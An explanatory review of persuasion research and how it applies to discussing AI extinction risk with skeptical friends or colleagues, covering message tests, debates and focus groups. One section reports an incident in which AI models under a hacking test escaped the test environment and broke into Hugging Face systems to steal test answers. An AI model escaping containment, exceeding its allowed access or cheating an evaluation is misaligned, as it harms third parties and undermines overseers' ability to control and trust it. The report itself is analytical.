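The Street Epistemology movement says on its website that its method "appears to help people readjust their positions on their own." No controlled trial of a full conversation seems to exist. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) say in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* that the method has "only anecdotal support," because testing long conversations with large samples costs too much.

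The researchers tested parts of it in a survey of 2,036 Americans. People rated their agreement with several conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and the researchers chose one that each person believed, preferably one rated near 8. Some people then discussed it with a chatbot that asked for their reasons and doubts without offering any facts. Others wrote their doubts in a text box, and others wrote their reasons for believing it. A separate group wrote their doubts about an ordinary claim about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

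Belief fell in all four groups, even among people who had just listed reasons in favor of the theory. The differences between the groups could have been due to chance, and the chatbot did no better than the text box. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflecting on a belief can weaken it, but they had no group that only rated the same theory twice.

The researchers had also picked people for their high initial ratings, so regression to the mean could explain some or all of the change. People gave the second rating immediately afterward, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

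Belief didn't fall significantly among the most conspiracy-minded people, or among those who said it was extremely important that their view was accurate. The researchers suspect that the second group meant they were sure they were right.

### Asking people to explain how something works

Most people think they know how a toilet or a combination lock works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) suspected that people hold strong views on policies such as cap-and-trade, which limits carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits, partly because of a similar illusion.

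In their experiments, after people described in detail how a policy works, they rated their own understanding lower and their views on the policy became more moderate. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not have this effect. This difference is the most useful part of the result, because people usually begin arguments by asking each other for reasons. In a third experiment, explaining a policy also reduced donations to political groups that campaigned on it. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) concluded that making people aware of their own ignorance "can be enough to rein in strong opinions."

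Other researchers have not been able to reproduce the main result. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two later papers that tried to replicate *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* and marks both as failures. In the first, published in 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio registered their plans in advance, then closely repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again said they understood the policies less after trying to explain them, but none of the key effects was statistically significant.

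The second paper, by Walker and colleagues in 2023, found the opposite of the original result. People took more extreme positions after explaining their understanding of a policy. One such finding doesn't prove that the question backfires, but together the replications give little reason to expect it to make anyone's views more moderate.

The illusion of explanatory depth has held up better in replications than the claim that exposing it moderates people's political views. If someone asks a colleague to explain exactly how engineers would switch off a dangerous AI, or how an AI would take over, the colleague may well admit to being unsure of the details. The replications suggest that the colleague could admit this and keep the same opinion. The question could still be worth asking, because the answer shows which step the two people disagree about.

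### Receptive language

People can also change how they word their side of a disagreement. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm to identify the words and phrases that make someone sound receptive, meaning willing to engage thoughtfully with opposing views.

*Four Steps to Help People Feel Listened To* (Minson, 2023) turns this into advice for ordinary conversations. The steps are to hedge claims, emphasize points of agreement, acknowledge the other person's view, and phrase things positively. Someone who opposes a lower speed limit could say, "That's pointless, because everyone will ignore it." A more receptive way to make the same objection would be, "We both want this road to be safer, and I understand why you think a lower limit would help. Some drivers might ignore it, though, so I think a crossing could do more good."

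This doesn't come naturally to most people. In later research by the same group, people who were told to sound receptive became polite and formal instead of showing that they had taken in the other person's point. People also judge their own receptiveness poorly. In one of the studies, government executives discussed contentious policies. Those whom the algorithm and their partners rated as more receptive were also considered better teammates and advisors, but their self-ratings didn't predict this.

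On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts during disagreements received fewer personal attacks. This is only a correlation, and people who write this way may also avoid the nastiest disputes. The researchers then tested a "receptiveness recipe" based on the algorithm. Readers found messages from writers who followed the recipe more persuasive and preferred those writers as future collaborators.

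People can call a message persuasive without being persuaded by it, and the main findings on receptive language don't include a measured change in beliefs. Receptive language may win goodwill without persuading more people, as good listening did in the canvassing experiment.

Receptive language could still be useful when people have to keep talking. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports that when one person uses this language, the other tends to pick it up. In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023) question whether persuasion is a realistic goal in disputes that have divided whole populations. In five experiments on disagreements about vaccines, they tested a short intervention meant to make future conversations more likely. For colleagues who will keep seeing each other, that may be a more sensible goal than winning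 the argument.

### Conversations across party lines

Many American organizations bring Democrats and Republicans together to talk, hoping they will dislike each other less. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) tested whether this works by pairing strangers from opposite parties for video calls. The experiments measured how people felt about their political opponents more than whether either person persuaded the other.

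In the first experiment, 478 people spent about 12 minutes discussing their perfect day. Everyone had a partner from the other party, but the researchers told only some of them. The two groups therefore had equally pleasant conversations, and comparing them isolates the effect of knowing that their partner was from the other party.

Those who knew felt 9 degrees warmer toward the other party's voters on a scale from 0 to 100 (d = 0.34). Santoro and Broockman calculate that this would reverse about two decades of growing hostility between the parties. People also became more likely to think the other side respected theirs. Three months later, both effects had disappeared (d = −0.02 for warmth).

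Even right after the call, when people liked the other party's voters more, their policy views were no closer to that party's. They were also no more willing to put issues ahead of party when choosing a candidate, or to talk politics with opponents.

A second experiment, with 338 people, tested whether the topic matters. Some pairs again talked about their perfect day, with or without knowing their partner's party. Others discussed what they liked about their own party, or what they disliked about the other party.

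| Topic, with the partner's party known | Effect on warmth toward the other party's voters |
|---|---|
| Perfect day | d = 0.41 |
| What I like about my own party | No significant effect |
| What I dislike about the other party | d = 0.15 (could be zero) |

People who took turns praising their own parties also felt much less listened to (d = −0.67). Criticizing the other party seems to have gone slightly better. It made people think that talking across party lines was more important, and it may also have moved their policy views toward the other side, though that result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. People may find it easier to admit their own party's flaws than to listen to praise of the other one. Each group had only about 85 people, so this idea needs another test before anyone relies on it.

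The people in these experiments were also unusual, because those who would hate to talk to an opponent had many chances to drop out. Of the 7,756 people who completed the first experiment's screening survey, the researchers invited 4,506, and 478 had a conversation.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. Rossiter and Carlson note that conversations across party lines have reduced hostility on a range of topics, in person and online. *Bridging the divide*, from CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, describes an experiment in which hostility was still lower after three months. The participants had expected talking to an opponent to be uncomfortable, but they enjoyed it as much as talking to someone from their own side.

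## What happens when people hear the case for AI risk?

People who read or hear the case that AI could cause human extinction usually rate the risk somewhat higher right afterwards. When they also hear counterarguments, the increase can disappear or turn into a decrease. These tests are mostly weaker than the experiments on conspiracy theories, immigration and vaccines. People who want the public to worry more ran many of the AI tests, often without a control group, and some tests measured which messages people liked rather than what they believed. None reports a follow-up survey weeks later.

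### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises public awareness of threats to humanity, ran some of the earliest tests. In December 2022 it had 500 American and Dutch adults read one news article or watch one video about the danger from AI, such as a Vox article that makes the case in 500 words or a video of Elon Musk. The group's *Paper Summary* reports that participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

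As at the Harvard book talk, there was no control group, so the arguments may not have caused all of the 6.8-point rise. The Observatory also asked people, before and after watching, to list three events that could cause human extinction. On average, 40% moved AI up their list or added it. But someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will probably think of AI when asked this, even if the video wasn't convincing. When a person's estimate of the risk fell, the Observatory recorded it as no effect.

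The group ran a similar test in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven news items. The table uses figures from the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*.

| News item | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Readers or viewers with some trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Time, article by Yudkowsky | 11 points | More than 80% |
| CNBC | 9 points | More than 80% |
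| CNN | 9 points | More than 80% |
| The Economist | About 8 points | More than 80% |
| Fox News, video | About 8 points | 62% |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 points | More than 80% |
| Fox News, article | About 4 points | 55% |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets have more influence. But Time published both the article with the largest effect and one of the two items with the smallest, so trust in the outlet can't explain most of the differences. Chance might explain them. If people's changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, an average of 50 people would have a standard error of about 3 points, and even the gap between the two Time articles could be noise.

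Wilson reports a more impressive-sounding result in *Effective AI Outreach*. One hundred Americans each read one of four short texts and spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about as many said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

Wilson asked people how the text had changed their concern, but didn't measure their concern beforehand. The question offered three ways to say "more concerned" and one way to say "less concerned," so people who picked an answer at random would have chosen "more" 60% of the time. Twenty of the hundred participants were Wilson's friends and family. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI did best, but the differences between the four texts could have been due to chance. The other three covered expert warnings, an analogy for superintelligence,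 and the way AI can take goals too literally.

A master's dissertation at Oxford used a better design. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

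The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk the most, and the hopeful one raised them the least. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were the same size, that is about 27 people out of 300 instead of 6. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low.

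All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could have been due to chance. Johanna suggests that the hopeful article seemed more credible and made regulation seem more likely to work. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

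Johanna also reports that fear explains much of the effect, but this is less certain because the experiment randomly assigned articles, not feelings. The canvassing studies that tried to show that stories work through empathy have the same problem. The experiment also used only one article for each tone, and the articles may have differed in other ways. The control group doesn't seem to have read anything, so some of the readers' answers could reflect what they thought the researcher expected. Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect" and says it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Even so, it is some of the better evidence that reading an article about AI catastrophe makes people think the risk is higher, at least for a few minutes.

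### Hearing both sides

Most people who hear the case for AI risk will eventually hear the case against it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, discovered almost by accident how much this could matter, while studying which arguments ordinary Americans found convincing. It polled about 570 people in four rounds, asking how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Each person then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and answered the original question again.

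AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports that, of the 500 people in the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the average estimate of 24% across the polls. If the arguments had no effect, and everyone who changed their answer was equally likely to raise or lower it, the shares who raised and lowered it would still differ by at least 5 percentage points about 7% of the time.

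The result reversed when the poll also listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it said the argument was fairly compelling. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. This makes the evidence that reading both sides left people less worried statistically stronger than the evidence that reading one side left them more worried. But it comes from far fewer people, and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments. One reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might reverse the effect again.

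The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from a set of ranges gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem normal. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says many answers were hard to make sense of as changes of mind. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

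People at the Harvard book talk also heard counterarguments, and their estimates still rose. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Kestin, who raised objections collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. Kestin and Soares wrote the paper about the event themselves. They also broke down the results by how much people said they had already heard about the subject, in a table that leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

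| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Stayed the same | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

An introductory talk would plausibly affect newcomers most, since they had the most to learn from it. The last row represents only two people, who lowered their estimates and described themselves as experts. People also rated their familiarity only after the event. Those who had heard an hour of new arguments might have rated themselves lower because they realized how little they had known, and those who had learned nothing new might have felt like experts. That would link low familiarity to large changes even if everyone had arrived knowing the same amount.

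Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but the newcomers had spent only one evening with one advocate, and a good speaker can make people more confident in a conclusion without giving them enough evidence to justify that confidence.

A public debate gives the two sides more equal time. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked an audience to vote on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The series declares a winner by comparing votes before and after the debate. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3% against the motion, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

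The swing is a poor measure of persuasion. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the final votes by email, and nobody knows how many people replied. According to a comment on that article, support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after. That difference could have arisen just because people who enjoyed the skeptics' performance were slightly more likely to reply.

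Munk Debates (2023) also said that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but 3% was the net change in the vote. That figure would have been the same if 20% had switched one way and 17% the other. Still, neither side gained much, even though 92% of the audience had said beforehand that they were open to changing their minds.

The responses to the article also show how hard it is to judge an argument when you already have a view on the subject. Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased toward taking the risk seriously, thought LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments. But one commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points of the evening, and accused Tegmark of attacking straw men.

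At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection as it came up, while AI Impacts presented counterarguments without answering them, and the debate gave both sides a closing statement. These audiences are too different to compare properly, but the results fit the idea that people respond to the balance of the arguments they have just heard. If so, tests that present only the case for AI risk overstate its effect on people who already know the counterarguments or will soon read them.

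### Which messages people prefer

AI Impacts included one argument as a kind of control. It was introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. With about 45 people for each argument, the exact order doesn't mean much. Still, the result suggests that when people call an argument compelling, they may not mean that it changed what they believe, or even that it made sense as an argument.

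The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, which is a problem for advocates who rely on it. One possible reason is that it included 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to human extinction. Someone who had just guessed 24% would have good reason to lower their estimate after reading that. The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast to manage. Arguments about AI as a rival species were somewhat less effective.

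In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested preferences more carefully. They work for the Seismic Foundation and two partner organizations and want the public to demand stronger policies on AI. In October 2025 they showed 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, to 1,063 Americans. Each question presented four messages chosen at random, and people picked the most and least compelling.

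Each person answered 15 such questions and so saw 60 messages in all, which means that each of the 18 came up about three times per person. A simple way to score a message in this kind of test is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown.

A message that people saw 3,500 times, picked as best 1,200 times and picked as worst 500 times would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method prevents people from giving every message top marks.

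Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health ranked lower, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

These rankings don't show whether any message changed anyone's beliefs. Each question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores balance out around zero and some message has to come last. The jobs messages could have finished at the top and the extinction messages at the bottom whether all 18 messages had made people much more worried about AI or none had made any difference. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't measure whether anyone did, and opinions were a poor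 guide to action in the British petition experiments.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health would have scored about zero without one very unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. A better-written extinction message might also have scored higher.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the ranking is low because people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. The message test didn't test any of these explanations, and Johanna's experiment is some evidence against the first. If reminders of death made people dismiss a message, the frightening article should have done badly, but it raised risk ratings the most. Perhaps people accept that the danger is real but prefer not to dwell on it, which would fit the poll in which most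 voters who expected extinction ranked other issues higher.

In the team's focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Starting with jobs therefore may not be the best approach for campaigners. It may also be dishonest if their real worry is extinction.

### A real incident as evidence

A concrete event may persuade people who find extinction too abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed that Americans rarely searched for "AI regulation" before August 2025, even after famous scientists signed public warnings. Searches rose that month, when news reports linked a teenager's suicide to conversations with a chatbot. Many other things could have affected searches that month, so this evidence is only suggestive.

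Engagious saw a similar change in its focus groups in July and August 2026. The firm ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, warnings from AI executives did not convince conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an AI that had escaped its test environment a few weeks earlier. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) says the story had "a sizable persuasive effect." Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible to them.

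The incident did happen. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that it had been testing how well some of its models could hack, with safeguards reduced for the test, when the models got out of the closed test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

Engagious' summary adds that the model engaged in deception. OpenAI's statement says that the models stole information to cheat on a test, but not that they lied to anyone. A speaker who wants to persuade a well-informed skeptic should leave out the claim of deception or find a source for it. The story is striking without that claim, and a single exaggeration could discredit it.

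People can also accept all the facts and draw different conclusions. A worried person might stress that OpenAI had tried to isolate the models and that they found a way out to reach a goal nobody had thought dangerous. A skeptic might point out that the company had reduced the safeguards and told the models to hack, and that Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the incident shows why AI safety needs open collaboration rather than companies working in secret, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The incident is good evidence that an AI can get out of a test environment, but much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction, which depends on many further steps.

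The focus groups are also weak evidence about how persuasive the story is. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or give any scores. It had no control group, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. People in a focus group also hear each other's reactions, so one horrified person can affect the rest. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear either the executives' warnings or the incident, with everything else the same.

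The firm also tested a script that made the optimistic case for AI, and reports that people didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. The firm doesn't say in its summary who wrote the script or whether any AI optimist approved it. If the script's arguments were weaker than the ones optimists use, the test is weak evidence of how people would respond to a good case for AI.

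Public awareness of the risk has grown over the same period. Since 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI in the question. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, 7% named AI or something like it in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. If the last two surveys each had 300 people, the rise between them is plausibly 3 to 17 points.

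According to the article, faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents may have caused the latest rise. That is plausible, but the surveys can't separate their effects from those of other news. People who name AI as a possible cause of extinction also don't necessarily think extinction is likely.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that the case for AI risk could make people care less about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news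 items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

Headlines about existential risk made people more likely to say that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, the effect was roughly d = 0.2, which is small, but people had read only a few lines of text.

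The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The one worrying result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.42 points smaller on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in that experiment, and after they corrected for this, the result was just short of statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought the impact would be 0.11 points larger, with a plausible range from about 0.2 points smaller to 0.4 points larger.

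In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This fits the low ranking of extinction messages in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, and it suggests that people who warn of extinction are far from crowding out the public's other concerns.

The experiments can't show whether extinction stories distract institutions. Someone filling in a survey can give every risk a high rating, but a government office that assigns its few AI specialists to one problem has fewer left for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as if they were human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

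### Chatbots and lasting effects

A conversation with a chatbot might persuade people more than an article does, since AI dialogues have changed people's conspiracy beliefs and policy opinions. Campaigners have already built chatbots that argue the case for AI risk and ask users how much their views changed. But users who leave a rating are probably not typical, and nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of such a chatbot. It is also unclear how people would react to an AI telling them that AI is dangerous. Some might take it as an admission, and others might wonder who had instructed the AI to say it.

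How long any of these effects last is also unknown. In nearly all the tests, participants answered the final questions in the same sitting, and the Munk Debate's emailed vote was too unreliable to show whether changes lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but results on other subjects vary too widely for that figure to be much help.

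If half of the 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's 2022 test came from the articles and videos, and half of that effect later faded, people's estimates would be 1.7 points higher than they would otherwise have been. By then people would also have seen many other stories about AI, some alarming and some reassuring, and any of those could have changed their estimates by more.

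## How far do the findings apply to a talk with a skeptical friend or colleague?

Corrections and specific evidence will probably work on a friend much as they work on strangers, at least for claims about AI that the friend can check today. It is much less clear whether any method changes a friend's forecast of catastrophe. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial in which people discuss AI risk with someone they know, so how far the findings apply depends on how closely such a talk resembles the conversations researchers have studied.

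### How AI risk differs from the topics already tested

When an AI model argued with people about the September 11 attacks, investigators had already established what happened, but nobody can establish today whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who tells a friend that 2% is too low an estimate of that risk is giving an opinion about the future, however good their evidence, and the friend doesn't have to treat it as a correction.

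Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. Kestin and Soares compare their Harvard audience with 1,321 AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023. The researchers' median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave much higher numbers than the rest. Nobody can honestly cite a consensus on AI risk the way a doctor can tell a hesitant parent that nearly all specialists recommend a vaccine. Hearing the median might raise the estimate of a friend who says 0.1% and lower that of a friend who says 50%.

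Many people also hold weak opinions about AI risk, or none. The conspiracy experiments included only people who had named a theory and could say why they believed it. In the AI Impacts polls, people's estimates depended heavily on the answer format, which suggests that many had no settled number. Weak opinions are probably easier to change, but the next article a person reads could easily change them back. A colleague who has worked with AI for ten years probably has firmer opinions, so it makes sense to find out first how much the other person has thought about AI risk.

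New events keep changing the evidence, too. Someone who looked into AI carefully in 2024 may be relying on outdated facts, and so may the person trying to persuade them. As with the dialogues about the attack on Donald Trump, arguments from evidence probably work less well while the facts are still coming in.

### Persuasion between people who know each other

The best experiment on persuasion within families is about climate change. Lawson et al. (2019) randomly assigned 15 teachers of 10- to 14-year-olds in coastal North Carolina either to teach a special climate course or to serve as controls. In the course, pupils worked outdoors on a local project and interviewed a parent about changes in the weather, but the teachers never dealt with the parents directly.

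The researchers surveyed 238 families before and after. On a scale from −8 to +8, parents' concern about climate change rose by 4.29 points more in the treated group than in the control group. It rose most among fathers and conservative parents, whose concern started lowest and so had the most room to increase. Daughters seemed to influence their parents more than sons did.

That is a large effect on the people climate campaigners usually find hardest to reach. Lawson et al. think one reason may be that parents trust their children, but they didn't measure trust. They also conclude that the effect on parents came entirely through the children's growing concern. Their main regression doesn't fit this well, because the course still accounts for about 1.6 points after they adjust for the change in the child's concern. The interview may have affected parents directly.

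The children seem to have brought the surveys home, so some parents may have given the answer they thought their child would like. Popular Science's *What kids learn in school can sway their parents' beliefs* reports that the researchers measured the change right after the course and that nobody knows whether it lasted. Parents also have reasons to listen to their children that don't apply to a coworker, especially about the world those children will live in.

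The evidence about friends is weaker. In *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,263 Americans twice, about seven months apart. People who had talked about global warming more often with family and friends gave slightly higher estimates, in the later survey, of the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing it. ScienceAlert puts the difference at 2 to 3 percentage points.

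Despite the paper's title, this doesn't show that the talks caused the change, because nobody assigned people to have them. People who thought more scientists agreed also went on to discuss the subject more, and this link was at least as strong. Orr, Borth and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the climate silence*, found that worry, perceived risk and social norms all predict how often people have these conversations. People who often talk about the climate therefore differ from those who don't in ways that could also affect what they come to believe.

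After the conversation, a friend may also discuss the topic with other people, who may shift their attitude again. Larson and Lewis (2024), in *Reducing Prejudice toward Refugees*, studied this in four Ugandan villages, where a random half of households had a nonjudgmental conversation that encouraged them to see things from a refugee's perspective. These households became warmer toward refugees. Over the next two to three weeks, the villagers discussed refugees more than usual, and people's attitudes moved toward those of the people they were close to. On average, the treated households lost some of their added warmth, while the untreated households became warmer. The few people who had reacted badly to the conversation seem to have made those around them colder toward refugees.

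Larson and Lewis describe a person's later attitude as a weighted average:

later view = (1 − a − b) × view right after the talk + a × original view + b × view of the person's social circle.

Suppose a colleague's estimate of AI risk rises from 2% to 6% during a conversation. Suppose also that a, the weight on the original estimate, is 0.2 and b, the weight on the average estimate of the colleague's other friends, is 0.3. If those friends average 1%, the colleague's estimate should settle at 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.7%. If they average 20%, it should settle at 9.4%. The weights are invented, but the example shows how someone's estimate could end up far from where a conversation left it without their learning anything new about AI.

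Effects might also spread from the person who had the conversation to the people they live with. Bond (2018), in *Contagion in social attitudes about prejudice*, looked for this among 191 people who lived with voters from the Miami canvass about transgender people. For the whole group, most of the effects could have been due to chance. Among those within 25 years of the canvassed person's age, tolerance was about half a standard deviation higher six weeks later. That is hard to believe, because it is more than twice the effect that Broockman and Kalla reported at three months for people who had talked to a canvasser themselves. Bond acknowledges that the sample was small and that some canvassed people may have filled in the survey for their housemates.

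None of these studies measured what happens to the relationship, which may be people's biggest worry before raising the subject. A friend can pretend to agree to end an awkward conversation, and a junior colleague may agree with a manager because disagreeing seems unwise. Both are everyday versions of the demand effect. Friends have an advantage over researchers because they can talk again. Showing people the same COVID-19 fact-checks twice didn't make the effect last longer, so a second conversation probably needs something new, such as an answer to a question the friend asked the first time.

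### Which methods are likely to carry over

| Method | Likely to work with a friend? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake about present AI | Likely | The friend can check the claim, and corrections rarely backfire, but the forecast may not change |
| Answering the friend's own reasons with evidence | Likely for facts, unknown for forecasts | Evidence did most of the work in AI dialogues, but about the past |
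| Telling a personal story | Doubtful | Stories changed attitudes toward groups, and one person's story is weak evidence of a probability |
| Listening warmly | Likely for goodwill, doubtful for persuasion | Good listening made people like the canvasser more but didn't add to the story's effect |
| Motivational interviewing | Doubtful | It needs mixed feelings and usually a decision, though it might suit a friend who is considering a job in AI safety |
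| Asking how something would work | Doubtful for persuasion | Replications failed, but the answer can show where two people disagree |
| Receptive wording | Likely to keep people talking, unknown for beliefs | Researchers mostly measured how people rated the speaker or message |
| Sending an article or video | Likely to have a small effect at first | Estimates usually rose right afterward, but counterarguments could reverse this |
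| Looking for a crux | Unknown | No trial with friends seems to exist, and experts who argued for months barely moved |

The entry on listening is based on the experiment by Santoro and colleagues, whose canvassers were strangers to the people they called. People usually know from several years of experience whether a friend listens, and ten minutes of attentive listening may not change that impression much.

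Presenting evidence is the most promising of these methods, but its best results come from conversations with an AI. Costello and colleagues think humans might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence. That would be hard, because the AI had specific facts about whatever theory the person named. Even so, participants who weren't persuaded often complained that its answers lacked depth or evidence. Someone who has read one book about AI risk will probably run out of good answers sooner than the AI did, and would do better to say "I don't know, I'll look it up" than to improvise.

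People may also react differently to a human. The supposed human expert in the dialogues by Boissin and colleagues was an AI, and participants had no history with it. A friend usually knows the speaker's politics and remembers their earlier predictions.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that people who believed their online debate opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving toward the opponent's view than people who believed it was human (plausible range 3% to 83%). This is a reason for caution in applying its results to a talk with a friend, though it is only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have decided their opponent was an AI because it persuaded them.

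### Looking for the crux

Two people can argue about AI without noticing that they disagree about different things. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper published by the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of speakers in AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Friends can do this less formally by asking what the other person means by "AI" or "catastrophe," what they think is already true, what they expect to happen next, and how much they would give up to prevent it.

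The next step is to find a crux. A good way to test one is to ask for numbers. If a colleague at 2% says, "I'd worry if an AI ever escaped and nobody could stop it," a friend can ask how likely that is within five years and what the colleague's estimate would become. The answers should fit together:

current estimate = chance the event happens × estimate if it does + chance it doesn't × estimate if it doesn't.

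Suppose the colleague's estimate is 2%, and they give the event a 20% chance of happening within five years and say it would raise their estimate to 6%. Then five years without the event should lower their estimate to 1%, because 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the colleague says that nothing could lower the estimate, one of the other numbers must be wrong. If the estimate would hardly change either way, the event isn't a crux, and the two of them can stop arguing about it.

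There is good reason not to expect too much from a talk with a skeptical friend or colleague. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) debated threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

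Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Friends could therefore choose cruxes that they can check within a year or two, and ask for each other's forecasts instead of guessing them.

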